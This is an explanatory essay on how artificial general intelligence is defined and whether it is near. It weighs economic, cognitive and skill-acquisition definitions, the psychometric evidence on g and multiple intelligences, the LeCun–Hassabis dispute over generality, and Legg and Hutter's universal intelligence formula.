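# Is artificial general intelligence near, and can human intelligence define it?

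## What is artificial general intelligence supposed to be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would match or exceed humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all said they intend to build AGI, according to *AGI*, a 2025 briefing by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. People disagree about which tasks count, which humans a machine should be compared with, and how many of the tasks it must be able to do. Depending on their answers, they can look at the same machine and conclude that AGI has arrived or that it is decades away.

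The machines in question are mostly large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings adjusted during training rather than from hand-written rules. Developers first train it to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and reason through problems. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

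### From book title to contract clause

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could take a human's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. His examples ranged from managing a mine to planning a battle. He did not require such systems to be conscious or to work the way a brain does.

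The researchers who made the term popular had not seen his paper. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who went on to co-found DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gives two reasons for accepting it. It was linked to "AI", and it echoed the g factor, the single statistical factor psychologists use to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He also acknowledged drawbacks, and in doing so already made a good part of today's sceptical case. He wrote that "general" was a problem because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general"; any actual system handles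 some kinds of problem better than others. He kept the word because some systems can still be more general than others.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the first people to use the term AGI were frustrated that the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative, implying that some colleagues were doing meaningful work and the others were wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" projects later contributed to progress in machine intelligence.

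Earlier ideas of what such a machine should do included physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", and a later test, often attributed to Steve Wozniak, required a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. They first covered cognitive tasks, then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to computer tasks that are worth paying for. The order wasn't this neat, since Gubrud was already writing about the replacement of workers in 1997, but the companies' definitions did move in this direction.

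OpenAI made AGI its mission in a Charter published in April 2018. The following year, it agreed with Microsoft that Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would lapse once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to determine when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the arrangement changed. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, the two companies had agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the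 end of the clause.

### Three families of definition

The definitions now in circulation fall roughly into three families, according to what they count as the achievement.

Economic definitions judge AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition is useful because it refers to something people can observe, and to the consequence most of them care about. But it also makes whether a machine qualifies depend partly on the labour market, because looking after a child counts as economically valuable work in a nursery but arguably not at home. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that the definition reduces social, engineering and scientific questions to one economic measure.

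Definitions in the cognitive family compare machines with the human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, uses as its reference point a system capable of "exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". It divides those capabilities into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then find where the machine falls in the human distribution for each faculty. A system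 above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty, while one with a serious weakness in even a single faculty would probably fail at some real tasks that most people manage. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme cannot yet be fully applied, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing. A 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors also defines AGI by human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard.

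The third family looks at learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". The measure takes into account the scope of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has already met, the knowledge built into it at the start (its priors), and the amount of experience it used. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent. Chollet argues for this definition using chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so we can rightly infer that a person who plays it well used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The machine's skill is then evidence of its developers' intelligence and budget.

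A hypothetical system shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose a company trains a model on detailed records of people at work. Without supervision, the model does jobs that account for four-fifths of all wages, and does them better than the people who held them. But it does not change after training, so on Monday it can't remember what a client told it on Friday. It still plays a card game invented last week badly after a thousand hands, though a twelve-year-old needs only five to learn it.

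This system easily meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. It fails the cognitive test because it scores far below the human median on learning and memory. Chollet would rate it poorly no matter how many professions it had mastered, because the company paid to train it in each one.

Suppose the company now retrains the system each night on millions of simulated hands, so that by morning it plays the new game well. The verdict under the economic definition stays the same, and the verdict under Chollet's barely changes because the system still uses a vast amount of experience. The verdict under the cognitive definition becomes debatable. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a deployed system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules. They accept that this has an awkward consequence, which they compare to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Whether the system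 learns depends on whether the nightly retraining counts as part of the system or as something engineers do to it.

Published definitions also disagree about whether current systems are AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them into five families by what they measure, plus the position that AGI cannot be measured at all. It then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on staged levels of capability, psychological test profiles or skill acquisition. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve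 little weight today. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different things.

### Breadth and level

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for two measurements. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it handles them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models were general but "barely articulate", as Musser puts it in the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

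In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris built a grading scheme on this distinction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its upper levels. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a narrow Virtuoso. The chatbots of 2023 were general but only "Emerging", the level below Competent, which the team described as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.

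Scientific American pointed out that the team did not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must handle before it stops being narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scheme's two-way split between narrow and general systems and propose five grades of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures. Their view seems right, because a model that writes, programs and translates but cannot drive a car or run a meeting is plainly broader than AlphaGo and narrower than a person.

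Some disagreements about AGI are about how well a general system must perform to qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, holds that AGI arrived with the first language models because they could attempt almost any task put to them in words. His standard requires generality but only a low level of performance. He also complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, which is generality at the highest level of performance. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model might amount to AGI, some listeners were bound to have the lower standard in mind and others the higher one.

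### Two sceptical claims

People who doubt the AI companies' forecasts tend to make one of two claims, and often slide from one to the other.

One claim is that AGI is far off because today's systems lack abilities that will take a long time to develop. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn what it knows. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. Neither complaint includes an estimate of when the gap will close. To conclude that AGI is far off, a sceptic also has to show that closing these gaps will take a long time.

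The other claim is that AGI has no clear meaning because human intelligence cannot be used to define it. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, plan badly partly because they learn fast and flexibly. A variant of the claim is that human intelligence is coherent but too specialised for the problems of one species to be called "general".

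Hanna and Bender (2025) contend in *The Myth of AGI* that the definitions mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people offering them, and the $100 billion test lends them some support. This complaint about motives is separate from the second claim. Companies could define the term to suit themselves even if psychologists had shown human intelligence to be one measurable quantity, and the term could still be hopeless if everyone using it had nothing to gain from it.

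The claim that AGI is far off and the claim that the term is vague are separate, and neither implies the other. AGI may be far off even if the term is clear. Chollet had a precise definition in 2019, and it helped him see that the AI of the day fell short because it was brittle and data-hungry. A term can also be vague when the thing it describes is close. "Middle-aged" has no sharp boundary, but a person can still be close to it. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay opposing the race to AGI, makes both points behind the vagueness argument: people differ so much that there is no single "human level", and intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine may be strong in some and weak in others. The essay still treats AGI as a danger to be stopped.

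Taken literally, the claim that "AGI" means nothing conflicts with the claim that AGI is far off, because if the term means nothing, the second claim means nothing either. A sceptic who wants to keep both has to restate the first as the claim that AGI is decades away on every reasonable definition. That can be checked one definition at a time. If AGI is decades away on all of them, the vagueness of the term hardly matters. If it is two years away on one definition and thirty on another, people who say that AGI is near or far tell us very little until they say which definition they mean.

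## Is human intelligence one thing or many?

The popular argument that AGI has no clear meaning is that people have about eight kinds of intelligence, and AI companies are copying only the logical kind. On this view, a machine that reasons well has an eighth of what a person has, so "general" is the wrong word for it, and a machine with all eight kinds must be a long way off.

The eight kinds come from the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner. His book *Frames of Mind* (1983) proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added a naturalistic one, for recognising and classifying living things. Sify's *Building AGI not as a monolith but as a federation* uses the list as a blueprint for building specialised intelligences and joining them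 into a general one. The futurist Ross Dawson, in *It is ridiculous to predict when AI reaches human-level intelligence*, thinks even Gardner's list is too short, and objects that forecasts of human-level AI treat intelligence as a single quantity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The AI Cargo Cult*, compares intelligences to symphonies, which differ in pitch and melody as well as loudness, and concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

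The argument also appears in Cem Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a tally of some 10,000 predictions kept by the research firm AIMultiple, where "Intelligence is multi-dimensional" comes first among the arguments against AGI. In May 2025, the edition titled *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* said AGI would be "different, not superior to human intelligence". By November 2026, this had softened to "not necessarily superior". The later wording is better, because a machine that differs from people in many ways could still outperform them in all of those ways.

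AGI covers more than logic. Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties include perception and social cognition, and a large language model works primarily with language. Whether people have separate intelligences is a harder question, and psychologists have collected evidence on it for more than a century.

### What Spearman found in the classroom

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in *General Intelligence* (1904) that schoolchildren who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. He measured this with correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. At one preparatory school, he compared marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics, musical ability, and the ability to tell two similar tones apart. Every correlation was positive, from 0.40 between musical ability and telling tones apart to 0.83 between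 Classics and French. Even Classics and telling tones apart had a correlation of 0.66.

Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, across many tests. It is among the most reliable findings in their field.

Spearman suspected that the true correlations were stronger than the raw figures, because inaccurate tests weaken the measured correlation. He corrected for this by dividing the correlation between two measures by a figure based on how consistent each was when repeated. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same numbered bands on a target. Their results correlated at only 0.52, but neither shot consistently. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives almost exactly 1, the right answer for two people aiming at the same thing. When Spearman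 applied the method to village schoolchildren, he again got about 1 for the correlation between what their intelligence ratings had in common and what their sensory tests had in common. He concluded that a single "General Intelligence" lay behind both.

The shooting test also shows the weak point in Spearman's reasoning. He knew that the shooters had one target because he had put it there, but for the children he had only the correlations. He cautiously attributed these to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and much of the later dispute is about whether there is one function or a group.

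The *g* factor is the modern form of his idea. In the simplest model, each test score depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the tests share only *g*, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a pattern puzzle 0.7 and an arithmetic test 0.6. Vocabulary and puzzles should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and arithmetic at 0.48, and puzzles and arithmetic at 0.42.

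Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that *g* accounts for. In this example the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual range for real tests as 40–60%, and reports that *g* also predicts school results, job performance, income and longevity.

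The simple model can fail. If a second arithmetic test also has a loading of 0.6, the two arithmetic tests should correlate at 0.36. If they correlate at 0.6 instead, they share something besides *g*. Spearman himself found a small departure from the model when Latin and French papers correlated at 0.86 rather than 1 after correction, so each language had something of its own. Later researchers used larger and more varied sets of tests, found many clusters of tests that shared something besides *g*, and added "group factors" for verbal, spatial and other abilities.

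The 40–60% figure describes differences between people, not the proportion of the mind that is general. If every adult could recognise faces equally well, face recognition would contribute nothing to *g*, however much a mind needed it. A high *g* score therefore means that someone did well compared with other people, and a list of the tests with the highest loadings is not a list of the abilities a mind needs.

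### The search for separate intelligences

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities, which he expected to be independent. But scores on his tests of them correlated and produced a strong general factor. Thurstone came to accept that the abilities were correlated, and blamed part of the overlap on the difficulty of writing a test that measures only one of them.

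Gardner made a bolder claim and explained what would refute it. He and his colleague Walters wrote that if good tests showed a significant correlation among the intelligences, "the supposed independence of the faculties would be invalidated". *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (Waterhouse, 2023) reviews the few studies that have tested this. Visser and colleagues tested 200 people on all eight intelligences and found that scores for most of them correlated. Gardner replied that the tests relied too heavily on language and logic, so they were repeatedly measuring those two intelligences. Visser and colleagues answered that using words in a test doesn't by itself make scores correlate, and that scores correlate only if people who do well on one test also tend to do well on the others.

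Gardner's reply would be more convincing if he had supplied better tests, but he chose not to become involved in testing, and no standard set exists. One team gave 294 children tasks designed for his theory and a conventional aptitude battery. The scores did not yield one factor common to both, which partly supports Gardner. But the multiple-intelligence tasks shared a single factor, which they should not if the abilities are independent. Another team found that no model fitted its data very well, and that in the best one the intelligences were correlated but partly distinct. An earlier study did report independent linguistic, logical and spatial scales, but the evidence is mostly against Gardner.

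Defenders of Gardner's theory have turned to the brain instead. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matches more than 500 studies of brain function to the skills in his eight categories, but acknowledges that there are no tests to measure the eight intelligences. Waterhouse objects that brain networks serve several functions and that nobody has directly looked for a dedicated network for each intelligence. Even a close match would not settle whether intelligence is one thing or many, because people who are good at one skill may also tend to be good at another that uses a different part of the brain, just as taller people tend to have bigger feet.

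The psychologist Robert Sternberg divided intelligence into just three kinds: analytic, creative and practical. He argued that conventional tests capture only the analytic kind and miss, for example, the unspoken know-how people pick up in a job. For his theory to hold, the three must be largely uncorrelated, and each must predict something about people's lives that the others do not. When Nathan Brody reanalysed data from Sternberg's own test, he found that almost all of its predictive power came from one general factor. Sternberg may still be right that ordinary tests leave out things that matter at work, but his three intelligences have not proved as separate as his theory requires.

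### A map with *g* at the top

Most test designers now use a scheme that includes both the general factor, *g*, and the separate abilities. It combines two theories that disagreed about *g*. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. The two correlate, but fluid intelligence peaks at around age 20 and then slowly declines, while crystallised intelligence holds steady or grows through adult life. Cattell and his student John Horn added further broad abilities but rejected a general factor above them. John Carroll included one after analysing a huge number of data sets. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review of theories of high ability, describes the three levels of Carroll's 1993 model: *g* at the top, eight broad abilities below it, and more than 70 narrow ones at the base.

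In 1997 Kevin McGrew combined the two theories into what became the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, but researchers still disagree about *g*. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), McGrew now recommends treating CHC as a family of related theories, although his analysis of 46 tests supports Carroll's version, which includes *g*, over two rivals. The number of broad abilities is also unsettled, since Carroll had eight and a later revision lists sixteen.

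Conway and colleagues object to calling CHC a theory. They regard it as an excellent description of which test scores go together, but it doesn't explain what people do in their heads when they take the tests. This limits its use to AI researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors drew on CHC for the abilities in their 2025 definition of AGI. It gave them a well-tested list of ways people differ, but it doesn't explain how the abilities work or whether a machine would need the same ones.

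### Correlations without a common cause

A general factor at the top of the map need not correspond to anything in the head. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses a thermometer and an economic index to explain the difference between a common cause and a summary. If several cheap thermometers are placed together in a series of rooms, their readings will correlate because the temperature of each room causes all of them. A share index also summarises numbers that tend to move together, but it is determined by the companies' results and does not cause them. Spearman's successors have mostly treated *g* as a cause, like the temperature. Three other explanations make it more like the index.

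Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest of them in 1916. He supposed that the mind has many small elements, which he called bonds, and that any test draws on a sample of them. For example, the mind might have 100 bonds, with a person's strength in one unrelated to their strength in the others. Each test draws on 60 bonds at random, and a person's score is the total strength of those 60. Two such tests will share 36 bonds on average (60% of 60), so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6.

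Suppose a psychologist gives people ten of these tests. Factor analysis of the scores will produce a strong *g* that accounts for about 60% of the differences between people, at the top of the range for real tests. Yet the model contains no general ability. The chance that a particular element appears in all ten tests is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%, so on average fewer than one of the hundred elements is common to all ten.

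Thomson's model can also reproduce the earlier example. If the vocabulary test draws on 64 elements, the puzzles on 49 and the arithmetic on 36, the expected correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, exactly what a single *g* with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give. Measuring those three correlations more carefully could not tell us which model had produced them. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that a modern version of Thomson's model is also statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

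Thomson's model has weaknesses. He never identified the bonds with any mental process, and Conway and colleagues point out that random sampling does not explain why tests form verbal and spatial clusters. Critics have also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks seem to share nearly all their elements. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, calls the model purely illustrative and notes that Thomson himself did not offer it as a description of the physical mind. That is fair, but an illustration is enough to show that positive correlations do not prove a common cause.

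Mutualism explains the correlations by how abilities develop. Van der Maas and his colleagues adapted equations that ecologists use for species that help one another grow. In their model, a person's genes and environment set a separate limit for each ability, but each ability also gains from growth in the others. For instance, a larger vocabulary helps a child follow an argument, and following arguments helps the child work out what new words mean. When growth stops, the level of each ability equals its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

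An example with two abilities shows how this creates a correlation. Each ability gains a fifth of the other's final level, and a child has a limit of 100 in both vocabulary and reasoning. Both end at 125. If only the vocabulary limit is raised to 120, vocabulary ends at about 146 and reasoning at about 129. Across a large population whose two limits are equally variable and unrelated, the final abilities would correlate at about 0.38. With many abilities that all help one another equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single-factor model in which every test has the same loading.

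Mutualism is a claim about growth, so researchers can test it by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about eighteen months later. Those with better vocabularies at the start improved more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a *g* model or one based on Cattell's idea that people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge. This is better evidence than correlations from a single day, though the study covers only two abilities and starts when most mental growth is over. Gilles Gignac argues against mutualism that *g* is stable from the age of three, when abilities should have had little time to strengthen each other. Van der Maas and Kan dispute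 his premise.

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory, which identifies Thomson's elements as psychological processes. According to the theory, a test question usually requires several processes. Some, such as picturing a shape from another angle, belong to one domain. Others, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, help control attention in many kinds of task. Different tests use overlapping sets of these processes, and no single process is necessary for every question. Scores correlate across domains because questions in every domain often require attention processes. Verbal tests correlate more strongly with one another because they also share verbal processes.

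The theory also includes a bottleneck, in that a person has to succeed in every domain a question involves to answer it correctly. Someone who is poor at one spatial process may get by with another, but a good vocabulary will not make up for failing the spatial part of a question. Conway and colleagues admit that they cannot yet specify the attention processes or explain exactly how these give rise to *g*.

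These accounts are compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues think that a central process, overlapping tests and mutual help may all contribute. They also note that a century of research has produced no agreement about what *g* is, if it is a cause. So *g* is well established as a statistical summary, but not as a single underlying power. Gopnik's remark that general intelligence does not exist is defensible as a claim about causes, but too strong if it means that people's abilities have nothing in common to summarise.

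### How much should each part count?

The eight-intelligences argument goes wrong even if Gardner's list is correct. An economy has many parts, but economists still measure inflation by pricing a basket of goods and weighting each item by how much households spend on it. We also can't predict when AGI will arrive from the number of intelligences. Eight independent intelligences could all be easy to build, or seven could be easy and one could take a century.

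Kelly's symphony metaphor also allows some simple comparisons. If a machine does at least as well as most adults on every ability on a list, it does at least as well overall, whatever weight each ability gets. Burnell and colleagues rely on this when they look for a system above the human median in all ten faculties. People would not need to agree on the weights, though they could still disagree about which abilities belong on the list.

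When a machine's abilities are uneven, whether it matches a human can depend on how those abilities are weighted, even if each is measured accurately. Suppose the median adult scores 100 on each of three scales, and a machine scores 180 for language, 160 for reasoning and 20 for remembering what happened last week. If the three count equally, the machine averages 120, above the human score. If memory counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, it averages 95, below the human score. If only the weakest ability counts, it scores 20.

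Psychometrics does offer a set of weights, the loadings on *g*, but they come from the way abilities vary together in people. Applying them to machines assumes that machthe abilities of machines vary together in the same way, which researchers have begun to check by running factor analyses on AI benchmark scores. The bottleneck in process overlap theory gives some reason to look closely at the weakest score, since strength in one domain often can't make up for weakness in another that the task also needs. How much the weakest score matters depends on the task. A law firm can ignore the machine's poor memory if it wants a single contract summarised, but the score of 20 may be the only one that matters if the firm wants a colleague who will handle the same client for a year.

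## Is human intelligence too specialised to be called general?

Human abilities could form a connected whole and still cover only a small share of all possible problems. People may call these abilities "general" because they rarely encounter the other problems. The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence "is actually quite specialized".

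A year later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way and that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. Gopnik also denies that general intelligence exists, but for a different reason. She points to abilities within the mind that conflict with one another, whereas LeCun and his co-authors compare the full range of human abilities with everything a mind might conceivably do.

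### From survival skills to chess

The argument starts with evolution, which tuned our ancestors for the skills that kept them alive in the physical world. Those skills now feel effortless. Walking across a room is easy for us but much harder to program than chess, which we find difficult. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. LeCun gives other examples in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive. Mathematicians once made careers out of filling in logarithm tables, and in old science fiction people tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral. Computers have long done both. So how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it is in itself.

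Goldfeder and colleagues say that people who call human intelligence general mean one of two things. They may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as plan, move about and think abstractly, or that people can specialise in anything they choose, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. The researchers object that in both cases people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it.

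Chess is their main evidence. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, shows how far a human can adapt to the game. Yet it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does, and LeCun says a $30 gadget will beat most of us. The authors conclude that Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, only good for a human. They add that many animals do things we can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes. In their view, people do have an impressive ability to adapt "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address".

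The point about effort seems right, but chess is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsen's losses to computers show that they play chess better than he does, which is separate from how general his intelligence is. Somebody who plays chess, tennis and the piano badly can still do a wider range of things than a chess program.

The phrase "tasks that we evolved to address" is also too vague to support the argument. People learn to play chess and solve integrals, though neither skill helped our ancestors survive. The authors could answer that these skills reuse older ones, such as planning and spatial reasoning. That is plausible, but then the range we evolved for includes anything those older skills can be used for, which might be very wide. If the range is simply whatever people can learn, the claim that people adapt only within it is as circular as the one the authors are attacking.

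### The exchange with Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun appeared on *EP20* of The Information Bottleneck, a podcast co-hosted by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, later one of his co-authors on the paper. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said the concept of general intelligence made no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He said that "we suck" at chess because we lack the memory and speed to explore the huge tree of possible continuations needed to choose a good move.

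Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains and today's large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". On the chess example, he wrote that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

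Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their paper that they were not confusing the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

They have the stronger argument on this point. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a system is Turing-complete if it can run any program a Turing machine can. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper is roughly Turing-complete, since they can follow a program one step at a time. If a chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move, Carlsen could run it by hand and play as well as the machine, but at one step a second, without sleep, his first move would take nearly 32 years. He could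 not run it without the paper, because a brain on its own has a fixed amount of memory.

Turing-completeness also concerns what a system can do once it has the right program. An ordinary new laptop is Turing-complete in the same approximate sense as a brain, but nobody considers it a general intelligence. A learner has to find the right program. In theory it could try every possible program until one fitted its experience, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and there are already more than a million programs 20 bits long.

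Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive because it appeals to what people have done, not to what an idealised brain could do. The same kind of brain that tracked animals has produced algebra, surgery and airliners. This took many generations, with the help of writing and tools, and no individual could build a 747 alone. But children born into any of these traditions can learn a good part of it within a few years. The authors' reply is about Turing machines and does not address this point.

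### Universal intelligence as a formula

The distinction Hassabis relied on has a precise form. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. This is the same Shane Legg who suggested the name AGI. They began with an informal idea, that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

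Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, the person, animal or program whose intelligence we want to measure.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance, so long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
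- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy case with three environments shows how the weights work. Two are simple puzzles whose shortest programs take 3 and 5 bits. The third is chess, assumed here to take 20 bits, which is unrealistically few. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million. A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.000001. A slow learner that earns half the reward on each puzzle and can't play chess at all scores about 0.08, roughly 80,000 times as much.

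Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They rank it below a very basic program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats whatever has worked best. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. This is a good answer to the argument from Carlsen, because the most demanding definition of intelligence on offer gives great weight to coping with a change of rules and almost none to beating a grandmaster.

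The weights are the most disputable part of the formula. Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones by citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which a tester would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

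The measure also has two technical problems. First, K, the length of the shortest program, depends on which computer runs the program. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable computers to be small, but a difference of only ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Second, no procedure can compute K exactly in every case. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

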